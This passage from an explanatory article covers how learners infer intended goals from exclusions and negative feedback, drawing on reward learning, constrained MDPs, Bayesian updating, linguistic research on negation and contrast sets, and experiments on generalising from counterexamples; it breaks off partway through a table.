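# Learning intended goals from negative feedback and exclusions

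## What an exclusion tells a learner and what it leaves open

Learning from exclusions means working out what someone wants from signals about what they do not want. An exclusion is any signal that rules out an option, such as a prohibition, a rejection, a penalty or a plain "no". Parents give exclusions to children, and people now give them to robots and chatbots. In each case the learner has to infer the intended goal, which is what the person wants to happen, as distinct from what they said.

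Suppose a household assistant is clearing the table and someone tells it, "Don't put that mug in the dishwasher." This is an exclusion. If the assistant was already carrying the mug to the dishwasher, the remark is also negative feedback, which is an exclusion given in response to something the learner did or proposed. Either way, the assistant learns one thing not to do, but not what to do with the mug, which other dishes the ban covers, or whether it has misunderstood the point of the job.

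### Three gaps

The remark doesn't specify an alternative. The assistant could comply by washing the mug by hand, leaving it on the table or throwing it away. Most people would wash it by hand and would usually be right, but they would be relying on what they know about mugs and kitchens. *I'm Not Mad* (2021), a paper on how negation changes commonsense inferences, has a similar example. If someone bothers to mention that a person doesn't put the potato in the oven, something else probably happens instead, such as the potato going into the microwave, and the person may still want to make dinner.

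Speakers sometimes leave out the replacement even when it isn't obvious. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of the feedback people give to conversational agents, found that it was often "under-articulated". Several participants had trouble putting the problem into words, and one said they knew what they wanted but couldn't phrase it so that the model understood. When a conversation went off course, users often failed to give corrections that referred back to their goal.

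The scope of the ban, meaning how wide a class of cases it covers beyond the one named, is also open. It might cover this mug, all hand-painted mugs, or every mug in the house. Grammar helps a little. Linguists use "scope" differently, to mean the part of a sentence that "not" affects, and they look for a narrower focus within it. *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020) discusses a sentence about UFO files not being released until 2008. Its focus is "until 2008", so readers infer that the files were released in 2008. Stress can also indicate the focus. "Don't put *that* mug in the dishwasher" suggests that the other mugs may go in, while stress on "dishwasher" suggests that some other way of washing is fine. Neither version shows whether the ban also covers a painted bowl.

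The exclusion also leaves open whether the goal has changed or only a limit on reaching it. The assistant's whole aim may still be to get the kitchen clean, with the dishwasher off limits for the mug. Or the mug may have been a present that the person wants kept from harm, in which case scrubbing it with steel wool would be no better than putting it in the dishwasher. Or the person may not have finished their tea. An assistant that guesses wrong can follow the instruction exactly and still do something the person hates.

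### Rewards, preferences and constraints

Computer scientists usually write a goal as a reward function, a rule that scores how good each course of behaviour is. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for getting a system to act in ways that collect a lot of this reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard account, in which an agent interacts with an environment and chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that selects an action based on the agent's current state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

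Textbooks often treat the reward as the goal itself. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for example, states that "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent." That is a fair description of the mathematics, but the reward a person writes can differ from the goal they intend. If a designer awards one point per clean dish, the reward function favors putting the mug in the dishwasher, and the remark at the table is evidence that the designer left something out. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build on the view that a reward written by a human is only one source of information about the intended reward. Other sources include corrections, punishments and switching the agent off.

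Preference learning gets the reward function from people's choices, so nobody has to write it by hand. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the usual procedure. People look at two outputs and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their picks from the scores *r* that it gives to each output:

P(people prefer output 1 to output 2) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

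Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The fitted model then guides the training of the system. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a rejection of this kind is always relative. The rejected output lost to one particular alternative and may still be very good.

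Neither method, as described so far, has a separate way to express a prohibition. A constraint provides one by setting a limit on behaviour that the designer keeps apart from the reward function. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the standard form, in which the agent maximises its expected reward subject to a ceiling on each of several expected costs. For the mug, the cost could be the number of times it goes into the dishwasher, with a ceiling of zero.

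A constraint differs from an ordinary penalty when a violation would earn a large reward. Suppose the designer subtracts 100 points whenever the mug goes into the machine. An agent that stands to gain 150 points by finishing the washing-up before the guests arrive will put the mug in. Under a ceiling of zero violations, no reward is large enough to justify doing so. The two are still mathematically close, because a common way to solve the constrained problem is to subtract a multiple, λ, of the cost from the reward. The *Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* interprets λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. A designer who uses a penalty sets λ and accepts however many violations result, while one who uses a constraint sets the tolerable level of violations, which determines λ. A person who says "don't" has usually set neither, so the assistant has to guess whether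 an emergency would justify an exception.

### Everything else, and the few things a listener thinks of

Logically, an exclusion leaves open everything it does not rule out, which is called its complement. If someone says not to put a mug in the dishwasher, the complement includes both washing it by hand and burying it in the garden. Listeners don't consider burying it, because they work with a contrast set, the few options in the complement that they think the speaker might mean.

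*Conversational Negation using Worldly Context in Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2021) uses the word "car" as an example. If something is not a car, it is more likely to be a bus than a pen, because "bus" can replace "car" in many more contexts. The difference between everything that isn't a car and the likely alternatives, called the contrast set, matters for anyone building a machine that handles "not". According to *Composing Conversational Negation* (2021), the alternatives produced by purely logical negation correlated negatively with human intuition, but the correlation became positive once the model also had context about the word. Finding out how people form contrast sets takes experiments, such as those on what listeners infer from "This is not a dog".

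### How much information an exclusion carries

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief when evidence arrives. For a learner that hears a message and wants to know the speaker's goal, it reads:

P(goal | message) = P(message | goal) × P(goal) / P(message)

The prior, P(goal), is the learner's belief about the goal before the message. P(message | goal) is the chance that a speaker with that goal would send that message. Combining the two gives the posterior, which is the belief the learner should hold after the message.

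Suppose the person might want any one of eight things done with the mug, including putting it in the dishwasher, and each has a prior of 1/8. Assume that a person who wanted the dishwasher would never forbid it, and that the remark has the same probability *q* under each of the other seven goals. The overall probability of the remark is then 7*q*/8. Each surviving goal gets a posterior of (*q*/8) / (7*q*/8), which is 1/7 because *q* cancels out.

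Excluding one of eight equally likely options raises the probability of each remaining option only from 1/8 to 1/7. We can measure this gain in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the person names the option they want, eight possibilities shrink to one, and the assistant gains log₂(8) = 3 bits. If the person excludes one option, seven remain, and the assistant gains log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. Naming the goal therefore gives more than fifteen times as much information. Exclusions become more informative as fewer options remain. The first four together provide one bit, and the seventh, which decides between the last two options, provides one bit by itself.

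The imbalance grows with the number of options. Lecture slides from the University of Liège describe a game in which a player searches for a submarine on one square of an eight-by-eight grid. A hit on the first shot gives 6 bits of information, while a miss gives 0.0227 bits. Each further miss gives slightly more than the last, but the player must miss 32 times and rule out half the grid to gain one bit in total. Most real requests have far more than 64 possible responses.

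These figures assume that every option starts out equally likely. That is seldom true with negative feedback, because it responds to what the learner did, and the learner presumably did what it thought best. Suppose the assistant was 90% sure about the dishwasher and had spread the other 10% evenly over the remaining seven options. Hearing "no" now conveys log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, slightly more than naming the goal did in the even case. Yet the assistant's uncertainty rises from about 0.75 bits to 2.8, because it has lost its one strong belief and has no reason to prefer any of the remaining seven options.

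*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) compares versions of a simulated agent that learned to navigate past obstacles to a goal from positive feedback, negative feedback or both. The version with only negative feedback improved slowly. The version with only positive feedback got stuck because its training treated every failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent had ended up, so the agent never learned that it had missed the original target. The version with both did best. This is only one task, and the positive examples were about substitute goals, so the result doesn't show that positive feedback is better than negative feedback in general. It does show that negative feedback about the intended goal can help when added to positive feedback about other goals, even if the negative feedback carries less information.

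### The literal reading and its hidden speaker

The calculation with eight options used what can be called the literal reading, in which the learner drops the options the exclusion rules out and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the two steps "zeroing" and "rescaling". The learner sets the probabilities of the excluded options to zero, then multiplies the others by a common factor so that they sum to one. If a person was twice as confident in one remaining option as in another, that ratio stays at two.

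Suppose the assistant gives the dishwasher 50%, washing by hand 40%, leaving the mug 8% and throwing it away 2%. If it reads the remark literally, it rules out the dishwasher and raises the other three options to 80%, 16% and 4%. The probability of washing by hand doubles, but it is still five times as likely as leaving the mug, so the remark provides no evidence for choosing between them. To conclude more, for instance that the person values the mug or that the ban covers painted bowls, the assistant has to assume something about the alternatives or about the speaker.

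Even the literal reading makes assumptions, and it can be wrong, because being told a fact can give more information than the fact alone. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, first illustrate this with the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is behind one of three doors, a contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. Read literally, this exclusion makes doors 1 and 2 equally likely. But suppose the host always opens a door with a goat and never the contestant's own. He had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but could have opened door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1. If he chooses at random in that second case, door 2 has a probability of 2/3 and the contestant should switch.

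Rescaling is correct only if the message was equally likely under every option it leaves open, a general condition that Grünwald and Halpern take from earlier work in statistics. Above, *q* represented the same assumption. Grünwald and Halpern also show that the condition holds automatically only when no two possible messages leave the same option open. Exclusions fail this test with three or more options, since "not A" and "not B" both leave C open.

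Another of their examples shows how unusual a speaker the literal reading requires. Suppose there are three options, and the speaker always rules out exactly one wrong option and might rule out either. The literal reading is then right for every possible exclusion only if the speaker is equally likely to rule out either wrong option. With eight options, by the same algebra, the speaker must rule out each of the seven wrong ones with probability 1/7. A speaker who sometimes names the goal outright or says nothing has more freedom, but each exclusion must still be equally likely under every goal it leaves possible.

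People don't choose prohibitions at random. Someone might tell an assistant not to put a mug in the dishwasher because the assistant was walking towards it, or because dishwashers strip paint. If they wanted the mug thrown away, they would probably have asked for that. A listener who asks why a sensible speaker would give this exclusion rather than some other message is using a pragmatic reading, and formal models of it exist for instructions such as "Do not go into the water". The listener can learn much more this way than from the literal meaning alone, but can also draw the wrong conclusion by misjudging the speaker.

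### Questions to ask of any exclusion

Whether the learner is a child, a robot or a language model, four questions bring out the assumptions behind what it concludes.

- What are the alternatives? The answer may be a list of two outputs on a screen, everything a kitchen permits, or a contrast set that exists only in the listener's head.
- How did the speaker come to choose this exclusion? A reaction to a mistake, a rule written in advance and a random draw from the wrong answers can have identical wording and warrant different conclusions.
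- Where does the belief go? Probability taken from the dishwasher has to end up somewhere. It may spread over all the survivors in proportion or pile up on one neighbour. For a system with no explicit beliefs about goals, the thing to track is the probability of each behaviour.
- How far does the exclusion spread? A learner that stops at the single mug may ruin the next one, and a learner that extends the ban to everything breakable will leave the person with a sink full of plates.

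## What people infer from "This is not a dog"

A listener who hears "This is not a dog" expects the speaker to add "it is a wolf" rather than "it is a screwdriver", although both are logically possible because neither is a dog. Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues (2017) use this example in *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives* to argue that being an alternative is a matter of degree. A tarantula would be more surprising than a wolf but less surprising than a screwdriver, and a conference call would be the strangest.

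### How a sentence picks out alternatives

The linguist Mats Rooth proposed in 1985 that stress adds a set of alternatives to a sentence's ordinary meaning. For "John likes JANE", this alternative set contains every proposition of the form "John likes *x*", where *x* is some individual. Words such as "only" and "not" operate on this set. "John only likes JANE" means that he likes Jane and no one else. "John doesn't like JANE" rules out Jane and suggests that he likes someone else. In "JOHN doesn't like Jane", the alternatives have the form "*x* likes Jane", so the listener infers that somebody else likes her.

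If the speaker stresses no word, the listener may not know which part of the sentence to vary. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* gives the example "Rachel did not bake the bread". Rachel may have baked a cake, she may have cut the bread, or someone else may have baked it.

Rooth's theory identifies the part that varies but puts few limits on what can replace it. "Boy" and "submarine" are the same type of expression, so the theory allows either to fill the gap in "This is not a ___". But Kruszewski and colleagues point out that "This is not a boy" would suggest a submarine only in an odd setting, such as an eye test with pictures of boys and submarines.

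The cognitive scientists Mike Oaksford and Keith Stenning described in 1992 how listeners narrow down the set of alternatives. Their example was "Johnny didn't travel to Manchester by train". Stress shows whether to replace Johnny, Manchester or the train. If the stress is on the train, the replacement must be another means of transport, because the listener's general schema of a journey has a traveller, a destination and a means of transport. Knowledge of the world then makes some options unlikely, such as a ship if the trip starts in London. Vance and Oaksford (2021), in *Explaining the Implicit Negations Effect in Conditional Inference*, add that a plane comes to mind more readily if the trip starts in Dublin, or even if the conversation takes place there.

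Oaksford and Stenning concluded that the members of a contrast set should be as similar as possible to the negated item "in the relevant respects". A car, like a train, can carry someone to Manchester. A model railway resembles a train in many other ways, but it isn't an alternative because it can't carry anyone there.

Similarity probably matters because people mostly deny things that someone might have believed. The psychologist Peter Wason argued that "The whale is not a fish" is easier to understand than "The whale is not a motorcycle", because a person could mistake a whale for a fish. Herbert Clark's theory predicted the opposite, that a denial is easier to understand when the two things are obviously different. Later experiments by Cherubini and Mazzocco supported Wason's view. If a speaker bothers to say "not a dog", the listener can infer that the animal looks like one. This inference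 is pragmatic because it relies on what the speaker chose to exclude.

### Rating thousands of alternatives

Earlier researchers had relied on a few hand-picked examples. Kruszewski and colleagues made 2,649 pairs by matching 50 common nouns with candidates from several sources, including WordNet (a database of word categories), lists of free associations, and random matches. They put each pair into two sentences. One had the form "This is not an X, it is a Y", and the other had the form "There is no X here, but there is a Y". Online workers then rated from 1 to 5 how plausible it was that someone would say each one. Each sentence got at least ten ratings.

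They then kept only the pairs on which the raters agreed significantly more than chance would predict. That left 1,231 pairs for the first sentence and 1,203 for the second, less than half of the original list. They also dropped the pairs that matched a noun with itself, because people gave very different ratings to sentences such as "This is not a cat, it is a cat". The median ratings of the remaining pairs were as follows.

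| How Y relates to X | "This is not an X, it is a Y" | "There is no X here, but there is a Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Used in similar contexts (lizard, iguana) | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Subcategory in WordNet (truck, van) | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Same category in WordNet (goat, mug) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Looks similar (dress, trousers) | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Free association (giraffe, trees) | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Broader category (trumpet, instrument) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
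| Has the same use | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Random match (poplar, fuel) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The best alternatives were close neighbors in the ordinary sense, whatever WordNet called them, which explains why two of these rows look wrong at first. A subcategory would normally be a terrible alternative, since "This is not a vegetable, it's a potato" is a contradiction. But the 50 nouns were already quite specific, and most people would regard a truck and a van, or a coat and a jacket, as neighbors within one category. Meanwhile, many of WordNet's official neighbors had little in common. For example, it lists goats and mugs together because both words can mean a victim.

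To predict the ratings, Kruszewski and colleagues used word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which other words appear near a given word, in this case across 2.8 billion words of text. Words that appear in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are:

similarity(X, Y) = (**x** · **y**) / (|**x**| |**y**|)

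On pairs set aside for testing, the cosine alone correlated at 0.86 with the ratings for "This is not" and at 0.89 with those for "There is no". The researchers' own ratings of the test pairs correlated with the workers' at 0.89 and 0.93. A more complex model, trained on the ratings and given the whole sentence, improved on the cosine by only about 0.01.

The task was easier than those figures suggest. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the pairs people disagreed about tends to remove middling ratings. About a third of the remaining pairs were also random matches, nearly all of which scored close to 1, so a measure that could only distinguish sensible pairs from absurd ones would have done fairly well. Still, the correlations were also high within most individual types of relation.

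The cosine was too high for words that share a topic but can't replace each other, such as "lizard" and "tongue". It was too low for "panther" as an alternative to "cat", because people mostly write about cats as pets. It would also make "dog" the best alternative to "dog", since every word is most similar to itself. The data set contained too few synonyms to reveal this problem, which would affect sentences such as "This is not an automobile, it is a car".

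### Combining exclusion with similarity

A model of "not" has to exclude the named thing but favor things similar to it. Rodatz, Shaikh and Yeh tried to do both in *Conversational Negation using Worldly Context in Compositional Distributional Semantics*. They represented each word as a matrix and first applied a logical negation, which subtracts the word's matrix from the identity matrix and leaves whatever is least like the word. For "not a dog", this favors a screwdriver over a wolf, which is why logical negation alone correlated negatively with human judgements. They then combined the result with "worldly context", a mixture of the categories the word belongs to, weighted toward the nearest ones.

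In their toy example, the only possibilities are an apple, an orange, a fig and a movie. Logical negation of "apple" gives equal weight to the orange, the fig and the movie. The context is "fruit", which they define as 1/2 apple, 1/3 orange and 1/6 fig. Combining the negation with this context leaves 1/3 orange and 1/6 fig, with no weight on the movie.

Rescaling those weights to sum to one gives the orange 2/3 and the fig 1/3. This is still the literal reading, because the orange remains twice as likely as the fig. The contrast set comes entirely from the context, which had already ruled out the movie before the negation. A learner can read an exclusion literally and still reach a sensible answer if its prior reflects what people are talking about.

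The best combination had a correlation of 0.635 with human ratings. But world knowledge didn't always help. Three of the twelve combinations the paper reports for the same similarity measure still correlated negatively with the ratings. The method also fails on opposites. "Alice is not happy" suggests that Alice is sad, but the model can't rank "sad" above "cheerful", which appears in similar contexts to "happy".

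### "Not a piano" and "no piano here"

The right-hand column of the table is higher for almost every type of relation, and the gap is largest for free associations (1.6 against 4.1). Kruszewski and colleagues attribute this to how the two sentences are used. People say "This is not a piano" to correct a mistake about what something is, so the alternative has to be something a person could take for a piano. They say "There is no piano here" to report that something is missing, and the alternative makes up for it or belongs to the same sort of situation. "There is no piano here, but there is music" is fine, while "This is not a piano, it is music" is odd. Nobody would mistake a castle for a prince, but someone who finds a prince may be surprised that there is no castle.

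The instructions to the raters included an example with a goal. Someone making soup asks a friend for beans, and the friend replies that there are no beans, but there is corn. Corn is a good answer because it would work in the soup. In the other version, the cook picks up a can that turns out to contain corn, and "This is not beans, it is corn" only identifies the contents.

Despite these differences, the ratings for the two sentences correlated very strongly within nearly every type of relation, and Kruszewski and colleagues concluded that the choice of sentence had only a marginal effect. That conclusion seems too strong. A correlation shows whether the same pairs rank near the top in both lists, and it would stay high if every rating in one list rose by two points. Such a rise would matter to a listener deciding whether an alternative is plausible at all. The medians aren't a perfect comparison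 either, because the filter kept somewhat different pairs for each sentence.

### Asking people to finish the sentence

In 2021, Francesca Capuano and three colleagues ran seven experiments in which they asked people to come up with the alternatives themselves (described in *Pragmatic Reasoning in GPT Models*, Capuano and Kaup, 2024). Participants completed short sentences, some negative ("There is no dog here, but there is ___") and some affirmative ("There is a dog here, and there is a ___ there"). The affirmative sentences were a control, because people tend to put related nouns in the same sentence anyway. If negation has an effect of its own, the added noun should resemble the first noun more in negative sentences than in affirmative ones.

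Capuano and Kaup set aside their first experiment because it had too few participants for its design. In the other six, negation led to more similar completions in sentences about what is there, what someone sees and what someone wants, but not in three versions of "This is not an X, it is a ___". They attribute this to the affirmative version, "This is a goat, and that is a ___", which already sets up a contrast, so people give very similar nouns with or without "not". They also gave three of the tasks to language models, and GPT-4 reproduced the human pattern in all three.

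The negative sentences that showed an effect also contained "but" where the affirmative ones had "and". Because "but" signals a contrast by itself, it may explain part of the effect. Tack addresses this problem in a 2025 conference talk, *Activation of plausible alternatives in negation processing*. A pilot study with 108 German speakers found the same general effect, with more neighbors from the same category after negative sentences. A follow-up adds sentences that combine negation with "and", which should show how much of the effect is due to "not". The talk's abstract gives no results for the follow-up.

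### When nobody asks for an alternative

Both methods prompt people to think about alternatives. Capuano, Sorg and Kaup (2023), in *Activation levels of plausible alternatives in conversational negation*, tested whether "not" brings alternatives to mind unprompted. They used priming, which measures whether reading one thing speeds up the response to another. Participants read a German sentence meaning "There is an apple" or "There is no apple". One second after they finished, a string of letters appeared, and they had to decide as fast as possible whether it was a word. The string was a plausible alternative ("pear"), a related word that is a poor alternative ("seed"), an unrelated word ("brush") or a made-up word.

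If negation favors good alternatives, "There is no apple" should slow responses to "seed" more than responses to "pear", compared with "There is an apple". Data from 240 participants fit this prediction, with negation slowing responses by an estimated 17 milliseconds for words like "seed" and about half a millisecond for words like "pear". But the difference between these effects narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .07).

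Capuano and colleagues suspected that some of their alternatives weren't good enough. They had chosen most of them by asking other people to complete sentences, and some answers were far more popular than others. When they reanalysed only the items with the most popular answers, the interaction was significant. Since they chose this analysis after seeing the first result, they ran a second experiment with those 48 items and 540 new participants. The interaction was again significant, though only just, and the estimated difference was about 13 milliseconds.

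Two earlier versions of the experiment, which used "This is (not) an X", found no significant interaction. When Capuano and colleagues pooled all four studies, they estimated an effect of 10 milliseconds (95% confidence interval 4 to 17). So there probably is an effect, but it is small and may require an obvious alternative.

The cause of this effect is unclear. Negation made people slower to recognise "seed" but no faster to recognise "pear". The mind may be suppressing poor alternatives. Negation may instead slow every response, with a boost for good alternatives cancelling this out, although the experiments never found a general slowdown. Research on stressed words offers a possible parallel. Hoeks's *Discourse representations guide alternative set activation* explains that priming studies suggest related words of all kinds become active first, and listeners then settle on those that make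 a suitable contrast. Those studies did not vary the preceding conversation.

The number of options may also matter. In an eye-tracking study by Orenes and colleagues, people heard "The figure is not green" while looking at colored figures. When there were only two figures, they ended up looking at the one that wasn't green, but when there were four, they kept looking at the green one. Capuano and colleagues suggest that the deciding factor is whether one alternative stands out, since blue is no better a replacement for green than yellow is.

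### The case that "not" only denies

Jonathan Evans and colleagues have long defended a simpler view, that the immediate effect of "not" is only to deny something. A listener may then think of alternatives, but the word itself doesn't supply them. Much of the evidence comes from Wason's selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and a rule such as "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The visible faces might be A, B, 3 and 4. Participants have to choose the cards that could prove the rule false, which are A and 4. Usually fewer than 10% get this right, and most choose either A alone or A and 3.

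Far more people choose the correct cards when the rule is "If there is an A, then there is *not* a 3". The correct cards are then A and 3, which are also the cards the rule mentions, so people may choose them without reasoning any better. Psychologists call the tendency to choose the mentioned cards matching bias. According to Evans, "not 3" draws attention to the 3, and people don't notice that a 4 is relevant to the rule.

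Evans, Clibbens and Rood tested this in 1996 by spelling out the negation on the cards, so that a card might read "A letter which is not A" instead of "B". Matching bias disappeared. This was a problem for the theory that "not A" makes people think of the other letters, because someone already thinking of them should recognise a B without help. Oaksford (2002), in *Contrast classes and matching bias as explanations of the effects of negation*, defended the contrast-set theory but called this result its "only major anomaly", and argued that it might not come from how people normally interpret sentences.

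Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008), in *Matching bias in the selection task is not eliminated by explicit negations*, later repeated the comparison online with about 2,500 participants, because the original sample was fairly small and nobody seemed to have replicated the result. Spelling out the negations reduced matching bias but didn't remove it. Their analysis suggests that a "not" in the rule leads people to test the opposite of the rule, which would explain the bias without assuming that people fail to notice cards.

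People's choices also depend on how the cases are presented. Oaksford and Moussakowski (2004), in *Negations and natural sampling in data selection*, first replicated an experiment whose results had favored Evans's explanation. They then showed people 50 cases one at a time, in proportions that reflected how common each type was, and the choices fitted the contrast-set theory instead. A contrast set is usually much larger than the category it contrasts with, as birds that aren't ravens far outnumber ravens, and people could take this into account once they had seen the proportions.

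A related effect appears when people reason from rules. Evans and Handley gave people the rule "if not A, then not 2". When told "not 2", 61% accepted the conclusion "not A", which doesn't logically follow. When told "7", which is also not a 2, only 11% accepted it. Evans would explain this as another failure to see that 7 is a case of "not 2". Vance and Oaksford argue that such answers can be reasonable if the members of a contrast set differ in probability.

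They return to Johnny, who now makes 50 journeys: 20 to Manchester, 8 to Paris and 22 to Dublin. He takes the train on 5 of the 8 trips to Paris and never takes it to Dublin, so 25 of his 30 journeys to places other than Manchester are not by train. Someone who hears "Johnny did not travel to Manchester" should therefore be 83% sure that he didn't take the train, while someone who hears "Johnny travelled to Paris" should be only 37.5% sure, even though Paris is not Manchester. In three experiments, Vance and Oaksford taught participants probabilities of this kind in a short learning phase, and created or removed the effect by changing them. A theory based only on people overlooking unspoken negations doesn't predict this result.

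The two views may describe different stages of understanding a sentence. In *How reaction time measures elucidate the matching bias*, Prado and Noveck (2006) timed people as they checked whether cases fitted rules with and without "not". People were slower and made more mistakes when a case didn't match the items named in the rule, and both experiments supported the view that "not" only denies. But Prado and Noveck also write, in a passage quoted by Kruszewski and colleagues, that a search for alternatives arises "as part of a secondary effort" to interpret the negation, and that in some situations the first, narrow reading is enough.

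An earlier experiment by Kaup and colleagues, described by Capuano and colleagues, fits this sequence. After reading "The door is not closed", people named a picture of an open door faster than one of a closed door when the picture appeared 1.5 seconds later, but not when it appeared after 0.75 seconds. The priming study had a one-second delay after people finished reading at their own pace, so its results are compatible with a late search for alternatives.

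### Likely alternatives and wanted ones

A listener who hears "This is not a dog" has to guess a fact, such as whether the animal is a wolf, that doesn't depend on what the speaker wants. After "Don't put that mug in the dishwasher", the listener has to guess what somebody wants done, and similarity is a less reliable guide. A steam steriliser is similar to a dishwasher, but it is one of the worst places for the mug if the speaker is worried that heat will damage the paint. Oaksford and Stenning's "relevant respects" depend here on the reason for the ban, which the speaker hasn't given.

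Sentences of the form "She wants no X, but she wants ___" are closer to the problem of learning a goal from an exclusion. In the completion study, people gave nouns more similar to X after these than after "She wants X and she wants ___", so they seem to expect an unwanted thing to have a close substitute. But "she" is fictional, so there was no real preference to compare the answers with.

In *Grasping the Alternative* (Doyle, Friesen and colleagues, 2019), a puppet told 78 children aged four and five, and 30 adults, which of two toy foods to put in a shopping cart. Sometimes it named the food it wanted, and sometimes it said something like "The next item is not an orange". The children took longer to respond to the negative sentences, but the adults didn't. The children's eye movements suggested that they regularly looked first at the food the puppet didn't want. The negative sentences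 had a right answer because there were only two foods to choose from. If they were an apple and an orange, ruling out the orange identified the apple, whereas in a real shop it would leave hundreds of possibilities.

Larger exclusions also need a looser kind of similarity. In an example from Kruszewski and colleagues, "I do not want to watch a movie this afternoon" is better followed by "I want to study" than by "I want to become an architect", apparently because studying also fits into an afternoon. They leave open whether word vectors could capture this. Capuano and colleagues suggest that similarity matters so much in these experiments only because the sentences have no context. In a conversation, the alternatives would depend on what the speaker and listener expect of each other.

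Learning that an animal is not a dog makes a wolf more likely, but with a prohibition, similarity can count against an option. A child who hears "Don't touch that stove" should become more wary of other stoves, because whatever makes the first one dangerous may apply to them too. Whether the listener treats a similar option as a good substitute or as also banned depends on how far they generalise from the case the speaker named.

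## How people generalise from counterexamples and prohibitions

One simple rule is that an exclusion should extend to similar things. If wallabies lack a certain kind of bone, kangaroos probably lack it too, but this is much weaker evidence about tortoises. Consistent with this, in most experiments on this kind of reasoning, each new example of something with a property makes people more willing to extend the property to other things, and each example of something without it makes them less willing. But some counterexamples make people more willing, depending on how people think someone chose them, a belief psychologists call a sampling assumption.

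### Mozart, Nirvana and a falling rock

Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, gave 175 psychology students in Leuven short stories about recent discoveries. Each story came in three versions. In the baseline version of one story, the students read only that Mozart's music elicits alpha waves in the brain. The close-negative version added that Metallica's music does not, and the distant-negative version added instead that the sound of a falling rock does not. Other stories covered topics such as fruit, ships and types of glass, and each student read six stories, two in each version. After each story, they wrote down a rule that would explain the facts, then rated from 1 to 100 how likely three new things were to have the property. In the music story, these were Bach's music, Nirvana's music and a waterfall.

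In the baseline version, the average rating for items like Nirvana was 35%. It rose to 54% when people also learned that the sound of a falling rock lacks the property. If only similarity mattered, this information could have lowered the rating slightly, since a falling rock is not much like Nirvana, but it could not have raised it.

Adding Metallica made no difference to the ratings for Bach. Those already averaged 72%, close to the highest average in any of the experiments, so they had little room to rise. But an earlier study by Heussen and colleagues found that people thought the conclusion about Bach was stronger once they knew that Metallica's music lacked the property.

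The rules that the students wrote help to explain the result for Nirvana. The falling rock refutes the rule "all sounds". If the students had only dropped that rule, their belief in the others would have grown in proportion. Instead, an estimated 25% of the belief in narrower rules, such as "classical music", moved to the widest remaining rule, "all music". The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 2% to 51%, and more than a quarter of the rules in this version were too vague to classify. But the students' ratings were consistent with their rules. In the distant-negative version, students whose rule covered the whole category gave items like Nirvana an average of 73%, and those with narrower rules gave them about 25%.

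Voorspoels and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 students, using only animals as examples. Learning that dogs have a property and magpies don't made people more willing to extend it to donkeys. The effect was smaller, apparently because many people had already thought of "mammals" without the magpie example.

### Three ways to pick a counterexample

The literal reading can't produce this shift. That reading is correct only if the message was equally likely under every hypothesis it doesn't rule out, which depends here on how the speaker came to mention a falling rock.

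Let *n* be the number of things under discussion, *h* a hypothesis about which of them have the property, and |*h*| the number of things that *h* includes. Under weak sampling, the speaker picks one of the *n* things at random and reports whether it has the property. The chance of picking the falling rock is 1/*n* whichever hypothesis is true. Learning that the rock lacks the property therefore rules out the hypotheses that include it and doesn't change the relative probabilities of the rest, which is the literal reading.

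Under strong sampling, the speaker decides to give a counterexample and then picks one at random from the things that lack the property. There are *n* − |*h*| of those, so for any hypothesis that excludes the falling rock:

P(falling rock | *h*) = 1 / (*n* − |*h*|)

The more things have the property, the fewer counterexamples there are to choose from, and the more likely the speaker is to hit on any particular one. If two hypotheses *h*₁ and *h*₂ were equally probable beforehand, the odds of *h*₁ against *h*₂ afterwards are the ratio of these chances:

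P(*h*₁ | falling rock) / P(*h*₂ | falling rock) = (*n* − |*h*₂|) / (*n* − |*h*₁|)

This is greater than one whenever *h*₁ is the larger hypothesis.

Suppose there are only 12 sounds: four classical pieces, four rock songs and four noises, one of which is the falling rock. "All music" includes eight sounds and "classical" includes four. The odds of "all music" against "classical" start at 1, and the counterexample raises them to (12 − 4) / (12 − 8) = 2, so the probability of "all music" rises from a half to two thirds.

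With 1,000 sounds and the same two hypotheses, the odds would rise only to 996/992, or about 1.004. Strong sampling matters when the wider hypothesis covers much of the domain, but in an open-ended domain it gives almost the same answer as the literal reading. It is also a strange account of how people talk, because someone who offers a counterexample will usually look for a useful one.

Voorspoels and colleagues therefore propose a third model, helpful sampling, in which the speaker is more likely to choose a counterexample the more strongly it would lead the learner to the truth. With the 12 sounds, suppose the speaker expects the learner to reason by strong sampling. If the truth is "classical", mentioning a noise would leave the learner only one-third sure of it, while mentioning a rock song would rule out "all music" and make the learner certain. The speaker is then three times as likely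 to choose any given rock song as any given noise, so the chance of choosing the falling rock is 1/16. If the truth is "all music", the four noises are the only counterexamples and are equally useful, so the chance of choosing the falling rock is 1/4.

| How the speaker picks | Chance of the falling rock if "all music" is true | Chance if "classical" is true | Odds for "all music" |
|---|---|---|---|
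| Any sound at random (weak sampling) | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
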